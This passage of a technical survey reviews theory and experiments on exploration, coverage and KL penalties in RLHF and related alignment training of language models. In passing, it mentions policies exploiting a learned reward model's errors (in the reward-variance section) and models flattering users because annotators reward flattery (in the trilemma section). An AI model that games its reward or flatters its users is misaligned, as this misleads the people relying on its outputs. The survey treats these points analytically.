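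Finding a high-reward sequence is easy if the reward separates into independent pieces. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies sequences of m independent symbols, where the reward is the average of one reward per symbol. To beat the average reward by ε, best-of-n sampling over whole sequences needs n to be about exp(mε²), up to a constant in the exponent. Ignoring that constant, 1,000 symbols and ε = 0.2 require e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, sequences. Choosing the best of a few draws for each symbol avoids this exponential growth. The tokens of real text are not independent, and the reward for a text is rarely an average of per-token rewards.

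Cryptographic tools also help prove limits on token-by-token generation. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) includes a lemma based on pseudoentropy, the extra randomness a distribution appears to have when examined by fast algorithms. If a distribution has enough of a certain kind of pseudoentropy, fast samplers that build it in n steps must have an average error per step above a threshold that scales as 1/n. The lemma is about how well a distribution can be reproduced and involves no reward.

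### How the assumptions compare

| Source | Problem | Assumption | What fast algorithms cannot do | Covers improper learners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | KL-regularised alignment | Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis | Reach low regret with few labels | No |
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | MDPs with linear optimal values | NP ≠ RP | Get within ¼ of the optimal value | Yes |
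| Kane and colleagues, 2023 | The same, with three actions | Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis | Get within ⅛, even in some exponential times | Yes |
| Golowich and colleagues | Block MDPs without rewards | LPN at very high noise | Explore nearly as fast as they predict | Yes |
| Golowich and colleagues | Block MDPs with rewards | Pseudorandom permutations | Find a good policy using a prediction oracle | Yes |
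| Rohatgi and colleagues | Imitation under misspecification | Subexponential hardness of LPN | Nearly avoid the growth of error with length | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Finding a model's most likely response | P ≠ NP | Solve every case | Yes |

NP ≠ RP is a weaker assumption than the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies it. Both are about the worst case, so they imply only that some formulas are hard. LPN is an assumption about randomly chosen secrets, so a proof based on it shows that typical problems from the proof's construction are hard. This is not evidence that language models face such problems.

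Gaps between sample efficiency and computational efficiency are common in learning theory, and they do not depend on restricting learners to be proper. KL-regularised alignment with linear softmax policies is unusual because lifting that restriction closes the gap, provided the reference policy has good coverage.

### Does preference feedback add difficulty?

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to turn an algorithm that learns from scores into one that learns from preferences. The conversion uses an interface that keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm requests a score for a response, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better it is than a fixed comparison response. If they do, the interface returns their estimate of the difference. If not, people compare the two responses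 many times, and the interface calculates a score from how often each wins.

The original algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards, but it needs no more interaction with the environment than before. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how many responses the algorithm generates. In Foster and colleagues' terms, this filtering makes the exploration improper.

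The number of comparisons needed to learn from preferences grows as 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward gaps into choice probabilities. For the Bradley–Terry model, 1/α² is about 26 if reward gaps can be at most 1, and about 485 million if they can reach 10, because the curve flattens as the gap grows. SE-POPO avoids this flat region by replacing the opponent in stages.

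Wang and colleagues also prove that even unlimited preferences can be insufficient if the learner does not know the curve, or if the curve is a step, so that judges always choose the better response. If judges always rank a good response above a mediocre one and the mediocre one above a bad one, the learner cannot tell whether the mediocre response is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. It therefore cannot tell whether a reliably mediocre policy beats one that is good half the time and bad the other half. The KL-regularised optimum depends on exp(r/β), so finding it also requires knowing the size of the reward gaps, not just the ranking.

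Learning from preferences instead of exact scores cannot make exploration computationally easier, either. A learner that sees exact scores can use them to simulate Bradley–Terry choices, so a fast, proper and label-efficient algorithm for preferences would give one for scores, which would contradict Theorem 4.1.

### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make a much broader claim. According to their NeurIPS 2025 position paper, no RLHF system can have all three of the following properties:

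- it represents diverse human values to within an error ε;
- it needs only polynomial amounts of data and computation;
- it is robust, to within δ, against adversarial changes and shifts in the data.

They say they prove that a system for a global population needs at least on the order of 2^d operations if ε ≤ 0.01 and δ ≤ 0.001, where d is the dimension of the context. How serious this is depends on how large d is.

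The claim differs from a computational-statistical gap, which requires showing both that a small amount of data is enough in principle and that no fast algorithm can succeed with that amount. The trilemma combines data and computation in a single property, so a system could lack that property just by needing too much data. Sahoo and colleagues emphasise a shortage of data. They say that current systems collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar annotators, while true global representation would take 10 million to 100 million.

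The abstract also names no complexity conjecture. Nobody knows how to prove an unconditional exponential lower bound on computation for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Lower bounds proved without a conjecture usually apply to the number of samples or queries, or hold because the input or output is itself exponentially large. If there were 2^d contexts with unrelated values, for instance, a system would have to learn about each one separately, so a faster algorithm would not help.

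The paper also offers the trilemma as an explanation for sycophancy, the amplification of bias and the collapse of diverse preferences into one. A worst-case bound alone cannot establish this. A system might flatter its users because annotators reward flattery, even if representing everyone's values were computationally easy.

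## Experiments on language models: coverage, exploration and optimisation speed

Experiments can measure how often a model already produces good responses, and whether choosing which responses to label reduces the number of labels needed. They can also reveal causes of slow training that the theorems don't cover. They can't confirm that proper exploration is hard in the worst case, because Foster and colleagues' theorem covers every proper algorithm on problems of growing size, and a failed training run shows only that one algorithm failed on one task. Success on a benchmark doesn't refute the theorem, because the problems developers care about may be easier than the hardest ones.

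### Success within k attempts

Researchers usually use pass@k as an empirical proxy for coverage. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. It was first used for code generation, and Brown and colleagues used it in 2024 to study repeated sampling. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.01, this probability is 1% for one attempt and 92% for 256 attempts. At p = 0.001, it is 23% for 256 attempts.

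When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the coverage coefficient for a single problem is at most 1/p, and is close to 1/p when β is small. Pass@k therefore shows roughly how many problems have a coefficient below k. The theorems use the coefficient of the worst problem, which pass@k does not measure. A model that solves 95% of a benchmark within 256 attempts may still have a very large coverage coefficient because of the other 5%.

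Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replaced the worst case with a probability. For a target distribution π and a trained model π̂, their coverage profile is

Cov_N = probability that π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N, for a response y drawn from π.

This is the chance that a response from the target is at least N times rarer under the model. They proved that the profile determines, up to constants, how much reward best-of-N sampling loses relative to the target. (Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.)

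They then trained models on a graph-reasoning task and recorded pass@N, the coverage profile and the KL divergence from the data distribution. The KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. The KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile stayed the same.

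A developer who knew only the KL divergence would therefore overestimate how many draws best-of-N needs. The general bound based on KL suggests that it takes about exp(KL/ε) draws to come within ε of the target's reward. With a divergence of 5 and ε = 0.1, that is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ draws.

The coverage profile is hard to measure outside such a controlled task because it requires the target's exact probabilities, which are unknown for human-written text. The experiment measured how well the models covered their training data, whereas the alignment theorems concern coverage of the KL-regularised optimum.

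### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, from school problems to the AIME competition. They also tested models for programming and visual reasoning.

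Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) produced most of the trained models. This algorithm draws a group of responses to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It labels every response it draws, so its exploration is proper and passive.

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts (pass@256).

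A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's lead.

They also compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. On new problems of the type used in training, pass@1 after training was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256, depending on the algorithm. A model trained to imitate solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they measured. A network of that size could therefore represent better solutions than reinforcement learning had found.

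With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum of the KL-regularised objective multiplies the weight of correct answers by exp(1/β), so they are at least as likely as under the base model. The exact optimum would therefore match or beat the base model's pass@k on every problem and at every k. A drop in pass@256 must come from the training procedure or from a network that cannot represent the optimum.

Yue and colleagues used no KL penalty in their comparison of six algorithms. When they added one to GRPO with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply. A penalty this weak hardly keeps the optimum near the base model, since it allows the relative weight of a correct answer to grow by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰⁰. The test doesn't show what a stronger penalty would do.

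Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe one reason GRPO makes little progress on hard problems. If every response in a group fails, each one scores the group average, so the group has no effect on the reward part of the update. When each response has a 0.001 probability of success, all the responses in a group of eight fail 99.2% of the time. Online DPO has the same difficulty when both responses in a comparison are useless.

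Their remedy repeats three steps three times. First, they draw 256 responses to each training problem to measure how hard it is for the current model. Next, they fine-tune the model on a stronger teacher's solutions to about 20 problems, half that the model could barely solve and half that it failed to solve in 256 attempts. Finally, they continue GRPO training on problems of suitable difficulty.

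They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Averaging their scores over the three benchmarks gives these values of pass@256, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
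| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model originally failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases that they could solve before.

The average for ordinary GRPO combines very different results. The method lowered Llama's score by 15 points but raised Qwen3-8B's by 14, and on AIME 2025 Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher with it than with the curriculum version. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed is common but not universal.

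The teacher's solutions give the model outside information, so the curriculum's gains do not show that reinforcement learning alone adds abilities. Cai and colleagues compare the curriculum with the original model and with ordinary GRPO, but neither comparison separates the teacher's contribution from the curriculum's.

Some starting scores are also strangely low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved 15.2% of MATH500 at the first attempt, against 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the set-up lowered its score, for example by limiting response length, part of its improvement may come from learning to work within that limit.

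Other researchers have argued that ordinary reinforcement learning can extend a model's range if it runs long enough. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged training by Liu and colleagues, for this view. Yue and colleagues leave the question open. They found that using 32 responses per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly but did not close the gap to the base model.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as being able to solve a problem. A softmax model gives every response some probability, so in principle it can produce any correct answer. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, the problem will probably move from "unsolved" to "solved", although the model could already solve it. The experiments measure a change in coverage, and the evidence so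 far suggests that passive reinforcement learning does not reliably improve coverage on hard problems.

### Selecting diverse responses and rewarding diversity

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tests deliberate exploration both by choosing which responses to check, without changing the model, and by changing the training objective.

Both use the model's own internal vectors to judge whether a response is new. For each response, they average the vectors from the last layer over all its tokens and compress the result to 512 numbers, which form a feature vector h. Its novelty is

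hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + (the sum of h_j h_jᵀ over the earlier responses).

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. For example, if λ = 1 and all nine earlier responses had the two-number vector (1, 0), another response with this vector has a novelty of 0.1, while one with the vector (0, 1) has a novelty of 1. If rewards are linear in h, this quantity also limits how wrong the predicted reward for the new response can be, which is why bandit algorithms have long used it. Tuyls and colleagues were particularly inspired by Foster and colleagues' proof that exploring with such bonuses has computational benefits when the features are fixed.

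In the selection test, they drew a large pool of responses to each problem, repeatedly picked the most novel one, and sent only the selected responses to the checker. They measured the average number of responses the checker examined before finding a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-14b-Instruct, selection improved this efficiency by more than 50% over random choice on GSM8K, MATH, the programming benchmark MBPP+ and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. It helped for most other combinations of model and task, but not all.

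This procedure is improper exploration, and the experiment measures the reduction in labels that we would expect from the theory. The procedure doesn't reduce sampling, and Tuyls and colleagues say it is no more compute-efficient than ordinary sampling. That fits the hidden-response theorem, under which filtering can reduce the number of labels but not the number of draws. The experiment doesn't test realizability, and nobody has shown that correctness is a linear function of these vectors.

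For training, they added the novelty score to the reward in GRPO, comparing each response with the others in its group. Every sampled response still receives a label, so this is active exploration but remains proper. On AIME 2024, Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model solved in 256. Across AIME 2024, MATH and GSM8K, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's pass@256. It also avoided the drop below the base model's pass@k at large k.

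They compared the novelty bonus with "Unlikeliness", an existing change to GRPO that gives extra weight to rare correct responses. On AIME 2024, Unlikeliness was slightly better up to about 64 attempts, and the novelty bonus was better beyond that. So some of the benefit over GRPO doesn't require measuring novelty in the model's internal vectors.

The gains from selection and from training are not directly comparable. Selection reduces the number of calls to the checker on each new problem, but the developer must generate the large pool every time. The training bonus reduces the number of attempts needed after training, but this reduction does not measure how many labels the training needed. For a task that relies on expensive expert judgements, the reduction in checker calls is more relevant.

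Tuyls and colleagues used a bonus in the GRPO training loop rather than selection because it was simpler and took less compute, although they expect that selection would help there too. Using selection in the loop would be closer to the filtering that avoids the hardness result.

### Low reward variance and slow training

Training can also be slow when labels are plentiful, because a fitted reward model can score every response. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how long policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, take to improve a language model under such scores. These methods repeatedly estimate which small change to the parameters would raise the objective fastest.

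Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for every response. When the score of response y increases, the expected reward changes at the rate

π(y) · [r(y) − the average reward].

In the running example, where the only good response has probability 0.001, these rates are all at most about 0.001. The objective is nearly flat, so a method that follows its slope moves slowly.

Reward variance measures how much the reward differs between responses the current policy is likely to give. In this example it is also about 0.001. Razin and colleagues proved that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of the order of (reward variance)^(−1/3), where the variance is measured under the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold. To prove this bound, they had to show that the slope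 stays small for a while, because a flat start could otherwise lead quickly to a steep section.

Poor coverage causes low reward variance when good responses are rare, but variance can also be low when coverage is good. For example, a reward model that scores every bad response 0.50 and every good one 0.51 ranks them perfectly, yet the variance of its rewards is at most 0.000025. Razin and colleagues proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. Training is fast in the second case because the reward model scores one good response much higher than all the others.

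To test this, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B to follow instructions and used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. They trained five reward models on preference data that came from the policy's own responses in varying proportions, with the rest from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. All scores were on the same scale:

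| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, with low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained with the accurate, low-variance reward model improved much more slowly than those trained with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, this advantage can disappear because the policy starts to exploit the learned model's errors.

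After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in ArmoRM's score. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the increase in ArmoRM's score. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation does not show that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the increase in ArmoRM's score, with a correlation of 0.94.

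Another experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models, and the best reward model depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to give the best result as measured by ArmoRM.

Multiplying every reward by 10 would raise the reward variance a hundredfold, but it would also change the KL-regularised optimum in the same way as dividing β by 10. The learner would move faster, but towards a policy further from the reference policy and more exposed to errors in the reward.

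These results concern only the number of training steps that one family of algorithms needs, so they do not establish computational hardness. In theory, natural policy gradient avoids the flat regions by rescaling the gradient, but it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters. Best-of-N avoids them with less computation because it uses only the ranking of the responses. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for Best-of-N, however small the differences in score.

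### Why online training beats offline training

Online learners can collect new labels where the existing data are sparse, but online methods also do better than offline ones in practice when they collect no new human labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, investigates why.

The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and kept the human preference data, starting model and DPO loss the same for both methods. Offline DPO trained directly on the human choices. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model to those choices, drew 25 summaries per post from the current policy, and used the best and worst by the reward model's ranking as a new training pair. GPT-4o then judged how often each model's summaries beat ones written by people:

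| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second epoch of offline DPO raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training steps do not explain the difference. Reward variance cannot explain it either, because the DPO loss depends only on which summary ranked higher.

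The result is puzzling because the reward model contains only information that was already in the human choices. The paper proves that both methods reach the same solution if reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions and the optimisation is exact. Linear softmax policies meet the first condition when the reward model is linear in the same features. The gap must therefore come from something this idealised analysis leaves out.

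The explanation that held up best in the researchers' tests is that checking a summary is easier than writing one. A neural network may therefore need fewer examples to learn a good reward function than to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then turns the simple reward function into a policy, so the procedure searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The paper calls this "proper learning", which is unrelated to proper exploration.

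Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good as full-sized ones at picking the best of up to 25 summaries, which is evidence that checking a summary is easier than writing one. Larger reward models brought no visible benefit.

The researchers then tried to remove online DPO's advantage. They asked for two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge, and online DPO's lead shrank, with a score of 23.2% against 21.9% for offline DPO. In another test, they scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference, and a model that knew it could copy it. Online DPO then scored 0.352, slightly below offline DPO's 0.354.

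Both results fit the explanation, but each test changes more than how hard writing is relative to judging. For example, very short summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. The evidence is also limited to small models and one type of task.

These experiments do not test the theorems about exploration. The human labels were fixed from the start, so online DPO had no more information about human preferences than offline DPO. If the reward model counts as the source of reward, the method labels all 25 draws and its exploration is proper. Its success shows that generating more text can make better use of a fixed set of labels, a benefit that bounds on the number of labels do not capture.

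### Best-of-N and the optimal trade-off

Pass@k and win rates measure only response quality, but the KL-regularised objective also penalises distance from the reference policy. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) measured both to study how much reward the best possible policy could gain for a given KL divergence, and how close existing methods come to that limit.

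The gain follows from the formula for the optimum. Averaging r = β log(π⋆/π_ref) + β log Z first over responses from π⋆ and then over responses from π_ref, and subtracting, gives

reward gain = β · [KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π⋆)].

In the running example at β = 0.1, the two divergences are 6.43 and 3.13, and the gain is 0.956, which matches the rise in the good response's probability from 0.001 to 0.957.

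One can estimate the optimal policy's average reward without training it, by drawing responses from the reference policy, weighting each one by exp(reward/β), and computing the weighted average reward. The same samples give an estimate of the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, and reweighting them with different values of β gives the curve of best attainable reward against KL divergence.

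Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for summarisation with Pythia-1B and for safe answers to harmful prompts with Zephyr-7B, drawing 10,000 responses per prompt. They compared the curve with best-of-N for N between 1 and 10,000, and with PPO and GRPO after an extensive search for good training settings. At every KL divergence, best-of-N lay on or close to the curve, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of the possible gain.

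Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring regret on the KL-regularised objective. PPO and GRPO leave a large shortfall even when a reward model supplies unlimited labels, so a shortage of labels cannot be the cause. Best-of-N closes the gap by using more compute at inference time, when each answer can take thousands of samples, while a trained policy needs only one.

The estimated curve can miss possible gains where coverage is poor. If the reference policy gives its only good response once in a million draws, a sample of 10,000 will miss it 99% of the time. The estimated gain is then zero, and best-of-N appears optimal because it also misses the good response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates converge slowly when β is small. Their result therefore shows that best-of-N makes nearly optimal use of responses the reference policy gives reasonably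 often, but it doesn't test the rare responses for which exploration should, in theory, matter most.

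## What the results imply for alignment methods in use

Most alignment methods in use label every response they draw, so their exploration is proper and the Max-k-DNF theorem covers them. The theorem does not cover methods that filter responses before labelling. With either kind of method, poor coverage means needing more labels, more computation during training, or more computation each time the finished model answers a question.

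### Which methods explore properly

In the table, "source of reward" means whatever scores responses during training, whether a person, a program or another model. Foster and colleagues classify online DPO and XPO as proper, and the other classifications are this report's own, based on their definition.

| Method | Is its exploration proper? | What poor coverage costs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
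| PPO and GRPO | Yes | Labels and training compute | They score every response they draw, including all the failures |
| Offline DPO | Yes, if the reference policy wrote the responses | Labels | The dataset must be large enough to include good responses by chance |
| Online DPO | Yes | Labels and training compute | It labels both responses in every pair it draws |
| XPO and similar optimistic variants | Yes | Training compute | They need few labels, but choosing the next policy can be infeasible |
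| Best-of-N, then fine-tuning | Yes | Labels and training compute | It scores all N draws, and rarer good responses require a larger N |
| Rejection sampling after scoring | Yes | Labels and training compute | It discards bad responses only after paying to score them |
| Rejection sampling before scoring | No | Training compute, sometimes inference compute | It draws many responses but labels only the informative ones |
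| Search guided by step-level rewards | Usually no | Inference compute and step-level labels | It picks which partial responses to continue, so the finished ones are not plain draws from the policy |

Offline DPO falls outside the definition when people or other models wrote some of the responses. It still lacks the benefits of improper exploration, because the learner can't choose what to label next. When a developer uses best-of-N without the fine-tuning step, poor coverage increases the computation needed at inference rather than in training.

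The two kinds of rejection sampling can look alike in a description of a training pipeline. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 responses and fine-tunes on the best ten. If a judge scored all 1,000, the exploration was proper and used 1,000 labels. If a filter first removed 900 near-duplicates, the judge scored only 100.

Foster and colleagues get around their own hardness theorem with SpannerSampling, which draws pairs of responses from the reference policy. It requests a label only when the difference between a pair's feature vectors points in a direction that earlier pairs cover badly. A d-dimensional space has a limited number of new directions, so the number of labels stays bounded however many pairs the algorithm draws. It then fits a reward function to the labels, ignores that function's predictions in badly covered directions, and uses rejection sampling to turn draws from the reference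 policy into draws from an improved one.

The final policy also works by rejection sampling, so the number of reference draws per answer is roughly proportional to the coverage coefficient. A developer can avoid this repeated sampling by training an ordinary model to imitate the policy.

The guarantee for SpannerSampling is far from practical. With 100 features, rewards between 0 and 1, and β and ε both equal to 0.1, the formulas give about a million labels and a number of draws equal to 10¹⁴ times the coverage coefficient, ignoring constants and logarithms. Foster and colleagues leave open how much a better analysis or algorithm could reduce these numbers.

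Improper exploration is also not necessarily better than proper exploration. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training with GRPO on responses sampled with top-p truncation, which removes the least likely tokens before each choice. Strictly speaking, this exploration is improper, because the responses don't come from the policy itself. But truncation removes the rare tokens that might have led to an unfamiliar response. DeepSeek-AI uses it to keep sample quality high and the language consistent, not to explore.

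Search guided by step-level rewards can help most when responses are long. If the optimal policy makes the right token at most twice as likely at each step, the token-level coverage coefficient is 2, but the coefficient for a whole response of 20 tokens can be 2²⁰, or about a million. Foster and colleagues' multi-turn algorithm is guaranteed to benefit from this difference if the optimal policy is a linear softmax at each step. A step can be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof. Practical search methods usually lack this guarantee, and they depend on step-level scores that may be wrong.

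### Expensive labels and cheap ones

How much a developer gains from saving labels depends on what a label costs compared with a draw. Suppose it takes 22,000 draws to find a good response, each draw costs a tenth of a cent, and filtering reduces the number of labels to 100:

| Source of labels | Price per label | Total cost, labelling every draw | Total cost, filtering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $5 | $110,022 | $522 |
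| Fast program | $0.0001 | $24.20 | $22.01 |

Filtering cuts the cost by a factor of more than 200 for the expert but by about 9% for the program, and a filter that took any real computation would cancel that smaller saving. Laboratory experiments and slow proof checkers resemble the expert, while running unit tests or comparing a final answer with a known solution resembles the program.

A learned reward model lies somewhere between them. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, trained a Norwegian model using another language model as the judge. Each training step took 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt, so the judge graded 1,024 responses. Most of the computing resources went to the judge, not to drawing the responses. DeepSeek-AI uses simple rules to score reasoning and agent tasks, but for general tasks it uses a generative reward model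 with a separate grading rubric for each prompt. A reward model that writes out its reasoning can cost as much per label as the policy's own response.

When labels are cheap, the gap between label-efficient and fast algorithms matters less, because a proper learner can use more labels than the hardness theorem allows. The sampling lower bound still applies, because in Foster and colleagues' framework even free labels do not reduce the number of draws needed.

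A reward model's cheap labels also depend on expensive human ones. As the policy learns to produce unfamiliar responses, the developer needs new human judgements to check whether the reward model still scores them correctly. Label-efficient exploration is more useful for collecting these judgements than in the inner loop of reinforcement learning. A developer could select the policy's most informative responses for people to judge, refit the reward model, and then query it as often as necessary to train the policy.

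### KL penalties in recent training

The theorems describe an objective with a fixed penalty β, and recent training runs use a wide range of values. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a small study of automated peer review, used GRPO with a coefficient of 0.1. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 for school mathematics problems. *DeepTool* (2026) set the coefficient to zero for a model that reasons with tools. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics, removed the penalty because two GPUs didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference model. DeepSeek-AI varied the penalty's strength by domain and found that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics.

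There is a theoretical reason to weaken the penalty when a program can check the answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the "strict correctness gap" that a penalty on the whole policy causes. In the running example, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the optimal policy's rate of useless responses from 4.3% to about 0.0002%.

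A weaker penalty can also do harm. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move to a target viewpoint. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time before GRPO, 15.0% after GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.05, and 9.4% with a coefficient of 0.01. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO collapsed without its penalty when rewards were sparse. But that paper trained its models from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had produced the latest batch of responses, not from a pre-trained reference model.

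With KL coefficients this small, the lower bounds could be large. At β = 0.001, the upper bound exp(1/β) on the coverage coefficient is about 10⁴³⁴, so in practice only the base model's chance of giving a correct answer limits the coverage coefficient.

The theorems don't apply as written when there is no KL penalty (β = 0), because the linear softmax class involves division by β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then doesn't depend on the base model. The base model still matters, because training starts from it and the first correct response has to come from a policy close to it.

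The coefficient in a configuration file also differs from the β in the theorems. Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a problem the model solves half the time, so the division doubles the reward relative to the penalty, which has the same effect as halving β. On a problem the model solves 1% of the time, the same coefficient acts like a β ten times smaller. *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Aryabhata 2* omit this division.

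*ExTra* (2026) proves that when every response in a group earns the same reward, only the KL penalty, if there is one, affects the update. On a problem where all attempts fail, training with a fixed reference model therefore only pulls the policy back towards that model.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the usual estimator of the KL penalty in GRPO is biased in its gradient, so training doesn't follow the gradient of the true KL divergence. DeepSeek-AI corrected its estimator after finding that the original could put enormous weight on tokens that the reference model favours but the current policy rarely produces.

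### Losing coverage during training

Good initial coverage is not enough for every algorithm. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a one-prompt problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, still drives the probability of that response close to zero before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout.

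This can happen because REINFORCE raises the scores of rare responses slowly. A common response with a fairly good reward can therefore gain probability faster than a rarer one with the best reward, and push the rarer one's probability down. The number of steps REINFORCE needs to reach an accuracy of ε grows exponentially with 1/√ε. The proof uses exact gradients and gives each response its own parameter, so the slowness doesn't come from sampling noise or interference between responses.

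A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough for the policy to get within ε of the best reward also lets the best response become very rare.

Huang and colleagues propose combining a strong penalty with regular resets that make the current policy the new reference. If the learner solves each stage exactly, a stage with β = 1 multiplies every response's weight by exp(r). Ten such stages multiply it by exp(10r), as would one stage with β = 0.1, but no single stage requires a large change. ProRL and DeepSeek's earlier GRPO training already used such resets.

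For linear softmax policies, Huang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets need a number of samples and gradient steps governed by the base model's coverage. This is consistent with the hardness theorem because these methods label every response they draw, so the number of labels they need depends on coverage too.

### From frozen features to trained networks

The strongest published reason to expect linear theory to describe real fine-tuning is the "kernel regime", for which Malladi and colleagues gave some evidence in 2023. In this regime the weights move so little that the network's output is almost a linear function of the change:

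score(y; θ) ≈ score(y; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, gradient of the score at θ₀⟩.

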